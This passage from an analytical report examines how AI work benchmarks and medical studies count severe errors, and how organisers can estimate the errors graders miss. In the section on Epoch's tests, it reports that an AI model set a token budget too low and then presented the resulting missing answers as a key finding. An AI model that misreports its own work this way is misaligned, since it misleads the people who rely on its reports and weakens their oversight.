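The main results cover 20 general AI models and four clinical tools, which look up medical references before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. The 2.9% is not directly comparable to GDPval's 3%, which is a share of losses rather than of all cases.

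Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer can look exactly like a complete one, so graders comparing two documents would have trouble finding these errors. A list of what the answer should include helps graders find them, as it did in Surge AI's tax test.

Some of the other errors would also be hard to spot. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with preventive medication, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer, but the precautions make it look careful.

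The researchers also scored a doctor who does nothing. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI system they tested. In the other 63%, the list contained no action whose omission all three physicians considered severe, so an AI could not make a severe omission. Dividing by all cases therefore understates how often an AI makes severe omissions when they are possible. A system that made them in 20% of all cases would have made them in more than half of the cases where it could.

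The rates could be too high or too low. The AI grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions, severe or not, concerned counselling and follow-up, which a primary care doctor might arrange without being told. On the other hand, if two physicians rated an error severe and the third rated it moderate, it counted as moderate. The researchers also built the lists from the suggestions of eight AI models, so the lists might lack a vital step that none of the models proposed. Wu and colleagues say the rates should not be read as the frequency of harm to real patients.

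In the study's randomised experiment, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, some with AI help and some without. The same AI grader scored their plans against the same lists. Physicians did better with AI help, but still worse than leading models working alone.

However, that comparison uses a combined score rather than the share of cases with potential for severe harm. The score gives credit for recommending the right actions and avoiding the wrong ones, and a severe item counts 24 times as much as a mild one. A doctor could make fewer severe errors than an AI and still score lower by leaving out many moderately important steps. The result suggests that the AI's advice was better overall, but it doesn't establish whether the AI's or the doctors' advice was more often dangerous.

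### The worst of several attempts

An average score may not show how badly a system sometimes does when it repeats a task. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, therefore includes a score for the worst of several answers to the same question. This score measures reliability more than severity, since an answer can score low by leaving out many minor points.

The share of tasks with at least one catastrophic error in several attempts depends on whether failures are random. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on 1.8% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, 5.3% of tasks will have at least one such error in three attempts, and 17% will in ten. But if the model always fails on the same tasks, the figure stays at 1.8% however many times it tries. A user can catch random failures by running the model again and comparing the answers, but this won't catch failures that happen every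 time.

Wu and colleagues wrote ten versions of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice, such as an irrelevant item of medical history. All the AI systems did worse on the altered versions, though the clinical tools declined less than the general models. But differences between cases accounted for 50% to 85% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions of the same case accounted for the rest. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from particular cases, though this finding covers overall scores, not severe errors specifically.

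GDPval could provide a similar figure, because GPT-5 attempted every task three times. But it reports severity only as overall percentages, which don't show whether the catastrophic failures were spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few.

### Freelance projects that a client would refuse

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as the commissioned work. The index contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it meets the standard.

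The AI passes if its work is at least as good as the human's, so the pass rate is a win rate that includes ties. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which deliverable is the human's, because they use it as the reference.

The best AI agent in 2025 passed on 2.5% of projects. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems in roughly 400 evaluations into four categories:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
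|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several problems. These problems are also very different from the failures in GDPval's catastrophic category. For example, one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, which is useless but harmless. A client who opened the files would notice most of these problems.

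Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The table of problems covers the 2025 agents, so it may not accurately describe how the newer models fail.

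At least one of the newer failures is much harder to see. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. The picture should have come from the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. An evaluator would discover this only by opening the 3D model in design software.

The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate for four earlier AI models matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The center says the judge passed more work because it is poor at operating professional software and so misses flaws like the misshapen model.

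This doesn't show that human evaluators have the same weakness, because their verdicts are the standard here. In 2025 they took an average of 11.4 minutes per deliverable, a short time for a project that took days. Mazeika and colleagues audited every AI deliverable that passed, to catch flaws the evaluators had missed. OpenAI's severity study has no equivalent check of GPT-5's wins. The audit was a small job when the best agent passed about six projects. At a pass rate of 41.3%, it would involve about a hundred.

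The freelancers' work is also the standard for judging the AI's work, and nobody rated it separately. If a freelancer's floor plan had a wrong measurement, the evaluators could still pass an AI floor plan with an equally serious mistake.

### Work that an employer would send back

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The failure rate is therefore 35% if measured by criteria and 100% if measured by tasks.

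The 100% is partly due to task selection. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. A later test, Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the standard for employees.

Most of these failures needed revision but weren't dangerous, and would have taken a colleague some time to fix. In a more worrying case, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, which a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed.

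### Comparing the figures

The studies differ in what they count as a failure, what they divide by and who decides.

| Study | What counts as failure | Share of what | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Harmful or dangerously wrong if used | GPT-5's losing deliverables | About 3% | Experts in the occupation |
| Wu and colleagues | Potential for severe harm to the patient | All cases | 2.9% to 24.6% | Physicians rated the actions, an AI matched the advice to them |
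| Center for AI Safety | A client would not accept it | All projects | 84.2% (Fable 5) | Human evaluators |
| Hong and colleagues | Epoch would reject or revise it | All tasks kept in the test | 100% | Epoch, by its standard for employees |

Reported failure rates can differ widely even for a single model. Experts found about 18% of GPT-5's GDPval deliverables unfit for use, counting only those that lost, while evaluators for the Remote Labor Index rejected 98.3% of its freelance projects. Most of the gap probably comes from the type of work, since GDPval consists largely of documents and spreadsheets, while many Remote Labor Index projects require animation or 3D design. The standards also differ. Remote Labor Index evaluators might reject a deliverable for being worse than the human's, even if GDPval's experts would call it acceptable but subpar.

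Tests in tax and accounting mostly don't report how often AI fails catastrophically. Surge AI and Mercor score the share of expert criteria that an AI meets, but that share alone doesn't show how much damage missing the others would do. A missed criterion could be a formatting error or something as serious as the tax deadline that Astra left out.

None of the four studies in the table reports how often people fail severely. The law professors' flags for harmful answers cover both human and AI answers, but they concern harm to a student's learning. A direct comparison would be easiest to produce in medicine. Wu and colleagues have 606 plans written by physicians and scored against the same lists as the AI's, so the same data could show how often the physicians' advice had the potential for severe harm.

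## How to estimate the errors graders missed

Ordinary grading can't show how many errors graders missed. To estimate that number, a test's organisers can plant errors, compare what separate reviewers find, score the work against known answers, or have stricter reviewers check it again. None of these methods finds every error, and some also count errors that aren't there.

### Planting errors

Organisers can plant errors in deliverables and count how often graders notice them. To compare d_A with d_H, they could take the AI's and the professional's cash-flow forecasts for the same shops and count the rent twice in a copy of each. Each altered forecast would go to different graders, paired with the other side's unaltered forecast. If graders noticed the doubled rent in 40 of 100 AI forecasts and 80 of 100 human ones, the detection rates for that error would be 40% and 80%. With 100 planted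 errors on each side, the gap between the two rates has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

Graders don't always write down the errors they notice, so it is useful to check their verdicts too. Suppose the AI wins 60% of comparisons when graders notice no errors. If a decisive error were planted in the AI's work, its win rate would stay at 60% if graders never noticed the error and fall to zero if they always did. A fall to 36% therefore implies that they noticed it 40% of the time. If the error were planted in the human's work instead, a rise in the AI's win rate to 92% would imply that graders noticed it 80% of the time.

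These rates depend heavily on which errors the organisers choose. Litvak found that AI models caught the first set of errors planted in psychology papers too easily for the test to be useful. Litvak then made the errors harder to catch, partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best AI system caught 71 of the final 100 errors and the worst caught 30, whereas the same systems would have had almost perfect scores on the easy set.

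A planted error can also be too easy to spot if it conflicts with the rest of the document. For example, a wrong total typed over a correct one won't match the rows above it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) avoided this in an experiment with 214 people reviewing AI-written documents. The researchers put the fault in the AI's plan, for example by removing a step, and based the draft on the faulty plan so that the two agreed. In a spreadsheet, the equivalent is to change an early input and let the formulas carry the change through.

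Graders who find several blatant errors may start searching for more. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) kept the number per copy low by spreading 12 errors across three copies of each scientific paper. The errors covered four types, such as mathematics and citations, at three levels of severity. The AI reviewers also received a clean copy, which showed how often they reported errors that weren't there. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured false alarms by checking all 316 mistakes that an AI tool had reported in 60 published papers. It then planted 90 mistakes in other papers to see how many the tool missed.

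*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial of 607 peer reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal, and reported how often they detected major and minor errors and which types they missed. A breakdown by type is useful because the average detection rate for planted errors is a poor guide to the rate for real errors if the mix of types differs.

Planting the same error in the AI's and the professional's work shows whether graders check the AI's work less carefully, but not whether the AI's own errors are harder to see than the professional's. If the AI tends to leave out a tax deadline and accountants tend to mistype figures, a planted error such as a doubled rent figure represents neither. The organisers would also need to plant copies of real errors found in each side's other work, though these will underrepresent the kinds that people rarely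 find.

Litvak suggests estimating the total number of errors of each type by dividing the number of real errors graders found by their detection rate for planted errors of that type. If graders caught 10% of planted omissions and 60% of planted arithmetic errors, finding three real omissions would imply 30 in total, and finding 30 real arithmetic errors would imply 50. But the calculation fails for types that nobody catches, because both the count and the detection rate are zero.

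### Comparing two independent reviewers

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a set of spreadsheets, another finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer found about half of all the errors. If those 10 errors are about half of the total, there are about 20. The two reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so both missed about 4.

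The mathematician George Pólya proposed this estimate for proofreaders in the 1970s. As Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets it out, if a text has N errors and the proofreaders catch shares p and q of them independently, they will find about pN and qN errors, and about pqN in common. Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third leaves N:

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

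The idea predates Pólya's work. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to an 1896 method for counting fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and shows that widely used versions often underestimate the total.

Klazar proves that the estimate is nearly always close to the truth when there are enough errors. With only 20, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the reviewers had shared 5 errors instead of 6, the estimate would be 24, and if they had shared 7, it would be 17.

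Finding more errors won't make the estimate accurate if some errors are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose the spreadsheets also contain 10 omissions that neither reviewer would ever notice. The counts are still 12, 10 and 6, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30. The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder to catch than others. If there are 40 errors, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half, each will find 20 and they will share about 16. The estimate is then about 24.

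Litvak's results show that the errors reviewers miss can be far from independent. If the 11 AI systems had missed errors independently, at the rates measured for each, the chance of all 11 missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Together they should have caught all 100 errors, but they caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a second reviewer who works like the first adds very little.

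Reviewers who specialise cause the opposite problem. If one accountant checks mainly the arithmetic and another mainly the tax rules, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high. Pairing a person with an AI could have this effect. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human reviewers made 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty and overall contribution, while AI reviewers concentrated on technical details.

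False alarms also raise the estimate, because two reviewers rarely report the same false error. If 2 of the first reviewer's 12 errors weren't real, the estimate should have been about 17 instead of 20. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016), which extends the idea to many reviewers who each check only some of the records, assumes for simplicity that nobody reports a false error. In practice, a third expert would need to confirm each reported error before the calculation.

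This method needs reviewers to list every error they find, but GDPval's graders only explain their choices. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) specifies the counts needed: errors found only by the first inspector (6 in the example), only by the second (4), and by both (6).

### Scoring against answers and reviewing again

Comparing work with an answer key reveals errors without relying on a grader to notice them. Mercor measured its accountants' mistakes this way. The method depends on the key being right and covering everything important. It works well for a closing cash balance but less well for advice on whether to close a shop, where two good accountants might disagree.

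Keys can also be wrong, as some of the physicists' solutions were, so someone has to check each difference between a deliverable and the key. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which AI models extracted hospital quality measures from records. Nearly half of the differences between the AI's results and the staff's were due to human error.

When there is no answer key, organisers can ask stricter reviewers to check work that has already passed. In March 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a study of this kind using AI-written code for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The benchmark uses automated tests to check whether a solution works.

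METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 problems and said whether they would accept each one or ask for changes. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although every one had already been accepted once. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. On this scale, the models' success rate averaged about 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

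Without the human patches for comparison, the gap would have appeared to be 35 points, and readers would have blamed the AI for some rejections caused by the maintainers' ordinary strictness. The adjustment is valid only if maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It is also based on only 47 patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty.

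Many of the rejected patches worked. Maintainers rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the style problems, and notes that the AI had one attempt while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now old.

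METR's study checks an automated grader. A maintainer can see that a patch is badly written or breaks something the tests don't cover, whereas GDPval's graders are already people reading the whole deliverable. The 24 points therefore can't serve as an estimate of GDPval's inflation. The study's design is more useful, especially its mixing of human work with the AI's. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one of those problems.

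Stricter reviewers miss errors too. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A second review of GDPval's wins would find some of the errors graders missed, but organisers would still have to estimate how many remained.

### Giving reviewers an AI critic

An AI system can help a reviewer by listing possible errors to check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques. With the same gain, a grader who notices 40% of errors would notice 60%. But Recchia and colleagues point out that summaries are easier to evaluate than work that takes deep expertise.

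In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models. About 26% of the AI criticisms made points that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. An AI critic can therefore find real problems that several experts missed.

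An AI reviewer can also waste the experts' time. The best one, GPT-5.2, was correct in 86% of its criticisms, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers sometimes misunderstood a field's methods, lost track of material in long supplementary files, or exaggerated minor problems. A grader who trusts an AI reviewer could mark down sound work.

Several AI critics may add less than their number suggests, because their criticisms overlap. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. The human reviews were about twice as long, which lowers the share of matching pairs, but length explains only part of the sevenfold difference.

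The critic may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the deliverable, which is a greater danger for a win rate. In one of Litvak's papers, the deleted text included a statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. A careful reviewer would ask whether they had left anything out, but none of the AI systems did. If an AI author tends to omit such a statement, an AI critic may not notice the omission.

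A critic that helps graders find only the humans' errors could make inflation worse. In the worked example, inflation is 3.2 points when graders notice 60% of the errors on both sides. If a critic raised detection of human errors to 90% but left detection of AI errors at 60%, inflation would rise to 5.8 points by the win-rate formula, even though graders would catch more errors overall.

Using critics from different companies should reduce this risk but won't remove it, because all the systems Litvak tested missed the same seven omissions. Reviewers should also write down their own findings before they see the critic's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed people an AI judge's verdict, which biased their answers towards that verdict.

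### Correcting for missed errors and false alarms

Once organisers know how accurate their reviewers are, they can correct the share of flawed deliverables that the reviewers report. *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed deliverables that reviewers flag, and *specificity* is the share of sound ones that they correctly pass. The observed share depends on the true one in the same way that a reported win rate depends on the true rate. Rearranging that relation gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

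true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers rate 3% of deliverables as catastrophic. The true share depends on both kinds of mistake:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 40% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 98% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 60% sensitivity, lowering specificity from 99% to 98% halves the estimated error rate, because most deliverables are sound and even a small rise in the false-alarm rate adds many wrong flags. At 97% specificity, false alarms alone would account for the entire 3% of deliverables flagged.

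To distinguish a specificity of 99% from 98%, organisers would need to measure it to within half a point either way. That would take about 1,500 deliverables known to be sound, nearly seven times the number of public GDPval tasks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a margin of error for the corrected share and recommends a small trial first, to decide how many flawed and sound examples to collect. At 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, its formula implies about six sound deliverables for every flawed one.

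The correction can produce impossible rates when it relies on too few examples. The study of AI recommenders estimated specificity for a set of film recommendations from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

Kim and colleagues used the formula to correct their overlap figures, because an AI judge had decided which criticisms matched. From 164 pairs labelled by hand, they estimated the judge's sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. At that specificity, about half of the matches it reported between human reviewers would have been false. The corrected overlap between human reviewers was 3%, but it would be about 1% if the specificity were 95% and nearly 5% if it were 98%. The AI reviewers' corrected overlap of 21% would only vary between about 19% and 22%, because real matches were much more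 common among their criticisms.

The formula also becomes unstable when reviewers are only slightly better than guessing, because its denominator is then close to zero. Fiedler recommends reporting that denominator, known as Youden's J, along with any corrected result. When an AI judge marked biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's.

This difference makes it unsafe to use one correction for both sides of a comparison. In Fiedler's simulations, sharing a correction between two models could bias the result more than making no correction at all, and the same would apply to AI and human work. In the example with 40% and 80% detection, graders see errors in 12% of the AI's deliverables and 16% of the human ones. Dividing both by the average detection rate of 60% gives 20% and 27%, so the professionals still appear to make more errors than the AI, though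 they make fewer. Organisers therefore need to measure graders' accuracy separately for each source, which means checking human deliverables as thoroughly as the AI's.

### A test that would measure the inflation

Organisers of a suite such as GDPval could combine these methods to measure inflation directly. They would start by taking the human deliverable and one AI deliverable for each of the 220 public tasks. They should pick the AI deliverable at random from the model's attempts, whether it won, tied or lost. If a model wins or ties 85% of its comparisons, the sample would include about 187 wins or ties, and OpenAI's severity study didn't examine those outcomes.

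Two experts in the occupation would then separately review each of the 440 deliverables, without knowing its source or how it had scored. Unlike GDPval's graders, they would judge one deliverable at a time, redo the important calculations, open the source files and list every error they found. After submitting their lists, they would see critiques from AI models made by several companies and could then add to their lists. A third expert would decide which errors were real, which were decisive, and how severe each one was, using the same scale for both sources.

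The two expert reviewers would also miss some errors, so the organisers should give them extra copies with planted errors, including omissions. If the reviewers found 90% of the planted arithmetic errors but only 30% of the planted omissions, readers would know to trust the final count of arithmetic errors more than the count of omissions. The overlap between the two reviewers' lists would give another estimate of how many errors both missed, though it would probably be too low.

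New graders would next compare the AI and human deliverables as usual, choosing a winner and listing the errors they noticed. The organisers would then show them the confirmed errors in both deliverables and ask them to choose again. Inflation is the AI's win rate in the first round minus its win rate in the second. Because the same person makes both choices, differences in taste between graders largely cancel out.

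In the worked example with 8.4 points of inflation, about 11% of the verdicts would change. With one grader for each of the 220 comparisons, the estimate would have a margin of error of about four points either way. That is precise enough to show that the inflation is real, but not to measure a difference of one or two points between models. Reviewing three AI attempts per task would reduce the margin to between 2.5 and 4 points, depending on how similar the attempts were.

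Some graders may be reluctant to change a verdict they have just given, as the Greek teachers were reluctant to move away from a wrong mark. This would make the inflation look too small. To check for this, the organisers could show the confirmed errors to a separate, randomly chosen group from the start. If the AI won much less often with that group than in the other graders' second round, reluctance would be a likely explanation.

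The cost is modest for a company the size of OpenAI. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average review at $86. If a strict review costs twice that, the 880 strict reviews would cost about $151,000 and the new comparisons would add about $19,000, not counting the third expert's pay or the cost of preparing the planted errors. Testing the next model would cost a little over half as much, because the organisers could reuse the reviews of the human work.

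The results would be most useful if the organisers published these figures:

| Figure to publish | What readers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Wins, ties and losses before and after graders saw the confirmed errors | The inflation, with and without ties |
| Deliverables with a decisive error, by source and original verdict | e_A, e_H and how many flawed deliverables had won |
| Share of flawed deliverables in which the new graders had noticed a decisive error, by source | d_A and d_H |
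| Severity ratings for both sources, including wins | Whether the AI's work or the professionals' is dangerous more often |
| Planted errors found, by type, and reported errors that weren't real | How far the other figures could be wrong |

They should also publish the confirmed errors so that other accountants or nurses could dispute them, but developers could then train new models on the list. Litvak published every planted error despite this risk, reasoning that anyone could repeat the exercise with ten new papers. Replacing GDPval tasks that take a professional seven hours would be much more expensive, but OpenAI has 1,100 unreleased tasks. It could run the same review on some of those and keep the errors private.

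## Why rare severe errors can outweigh a high win rate

A company deciding whether to use an AI system needs to know what the system's mistakes will cost. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much money AI could save on GDPval's tasks, and their formula is a useful starting point. In one scenario, an expert asks the AI for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole job by hand if the AI's work isn't good enough. The expected cost is

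model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × human cost

where w is the AI's win rate without ties, which stands in for how often the reviewer accepts the AI's work.

On the public tasks, human work costs $361 on average, a review costs $86, and GPT-5 costs less than a dollar per task. At GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, the total comes to about $307 per task, which is $54 less than human work alone. A model has to win about 24% of the time to cover the cost of reviewing it, so GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, would have cost more than it saved.

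The formula leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

### Adding a cost for severe errors

The missing cost is an *expected loss*, the probability of an error multiplied by what it costs, summed over the kinds of error. With only one kind of severe error, the formula becomes

model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × human cost + p × L

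L is the cost of a severe error, and p is the increase, over human work alone, in the probability that a job ends with a severe error that reviewers missed. This extension is illustrative, and the values of p and L below are hypothetical.

If p is 0.5%, a severe error that costs about $10,800 cancels out GPT-5's $54 saving. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, counting ties. If the other costs stayed the same, that score would raise the saving to about $220, and at the same p a severe error would have to cost about $44,000 to cancel it out.

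| Extra probability of a severe error | Cost that cancels the saving at w = 39.0% | Cost that cancels the saving at w = 84.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $54,000 | $220,000 |
| 0.5% | $10,800 | $44,000 |
| 1% | $5,400 | $22,000 |
| 2% | $2,700 | $11,000 |

Professional mistakes can easily cost this much. Anna, the client in Surge AI's tax test, could lose a tax break on up to $250,000 of gain if she missed a deadline that her adviser never mentioned. At a tax rate of 15%, that would cost her up to $37,500.

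A system that wins less often can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a severe error costs $50,000. A system that wins 85% of comparisons but adds 1 percentage point to the chance of such an error costs about $641 per job, more than the accountant's $361. One that wins 60% but adds 0.1 percentage points costs about $281.

The $44,000 figure is probably too generous to the newer model. A higher win rate makes each job cheaper, but it also means that more AI work reaches clients, which can raise p because p is a probability per job. When a reviewer accepts the AI's work on 39% of jobs, a p of 0.5% means that about 1.3% of the accepted deliverables contain an extra severe error. If that share stayed the same while the reviewer accepted 84.9% of the AI's work, p would rise to about 1.1%, and the saving would vanish at an error cost of about $20,200.

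Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps asking the AI for new attempts until one is good enough. This raises GPT-5's saving from $54 to about $139. But every job then ends with an AI deliverable, up from 39%, so p rises in the same proportion as the saving, and the cost that cancels the saving is still $10,800.

### Two ways to pay for a missed error

An error that graders miss in a test makes the win rate, w, too high, which makes the AI look cheaper than it is. If a workplace reviewer catches the same kind of error, the company pays a professional to redo the job. If the reviewer misses it too, the client receives the flawed work.

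In the earlier worked example with a 59.6% win rate, the formula gives a saving of $128 per job. But in about 120 of every 1,000 comparisons, the AI won despite a decisive error that the grader missed. Suppose one in 12 of those errors is severe, a severe error costs $25,000, and human work has none. The true saving depends on how many of the 120 the workplace reviewer catches:

| Share of these errors that the reviewer catches | Saving before any harm | Severe errors reaching clients per 1,000 jobs | Saving after harm |
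|---|---|---|---|
| All | $85 | 0 | $85 |
| Half | $107 | 5 | −$18 |
| None | $128 | 10 | −$122 |

A company that judged its reviewers by their immediate savings would reward the ones who let the most errors through. The cost of redoing work appears in the accounts the same month, while the cost of a bad forecast may not appear until a shop has closed.

### How little a test reveals about rare errors

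If strict reviewers checked one AI deliverable for each of GDPval's 220 public tasks and found no severe errors, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 1.4%. At that rate, if errors are independent, 220 deliverables would contain no severe errors about 5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off for ruling a rate out. If the reviewers noticed only half of the severe errors, the upper limit would rise to about 2.7%.

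Dividing three by the number of tasks gives roughly the same limit. To rule out lower rates, a test needs many more tasks:

| Rate to rule out | Tasks needed with no severe errors | Tasks needed if reviewers miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Even GDPval's full set of 1,320 tasks could only rule out error rates above about 0.23%. The 6,000 reviews in the third row would cost over $500,000 at $86 each, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

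Running the model several times on each task wouldn't be a good substitute for testing it on more tasks, because its severe errors may recur on the same ones. Many tasks also carry no risk of serious harm. If only a quarter of the 220 tasks did, finding no severe errors would be compatible with a severe error rate of up to about 5% on those 55.

Measuring p is even harder because it requires comparing two small rates. If professionals made severe errors in 0.5% of deliverables and the AI in 1%, a study would need about 4,700 deliverables from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 21 times the number of public tasks.

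The average cost of a severe error is also hard to estimate when a few errors are much more expensive than the rest. Suppose that out of every 100 severe errors, 99 cost $1,000 each and one costs $5 million, for an average of about $51,000. A company that had seen 20 of these errors would have an 82% chance of having seen only $1,000 ones. In that case, it would estimate the average at $1,000.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

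Since a benchmark can't rule out rare errors, one alternative is to start using the AI under close supervision and relax it gradually. In October 2026, Utah approved a system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes them, quoting the company:

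| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No number given | A physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a slightly different account, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews in the third. Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written state approval to reach each new stage.

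The agreement target measures average quality well. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations. A system with exactly 96% agreement would have about a 79% chance of meeting the target on 100 patients, compared with about 6% for a system with 90% agreement. But the target counts every disagreement equally, just as a win rate counts every loss equally. A system could still meet the target if, in one of every 100 cases, it prescribed a cream the patient was allergic to.

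The requirement for no serious adverse events addresses severity, but it is a weak test in the first stage, because physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it harms the patient. The result then reflects the physicians' care as much as the AI's. The number of dangerous prescriptions they stopped would be more informative, but even if there were none, the AI's true rate of dangerous prescriptions could be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean 300 people if the app went on to treat 50,000.

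The third stage relies on sampling, which often misses rare errors. If the AI wrote 5,000 prescriptions a month and five were dangerous, a 10% sample would include at least one of them about 41% of the time. Reviewing every side effect will catch some of the rest, but not a case where the AI mistakes another condition for acne and the cream causes no reaction.

The pilot is still a reasonable gamble because it keeps L low. It covers only adults and only topical treatments such as creams, and it excludes severe acne. The system has to choose from treatments approved in advance, so it can't invent a dangerous one. Utah doesn't need to know that the error rate is below 0.1% if most errors would cause only a rash or another month of spots.

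In an earlier Utah pilot with more at stake, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including ones for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians will review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. If neither group had a serious error, the serious error rate could still be up to about 1.2% based on the first group and 0.3% based on the second.

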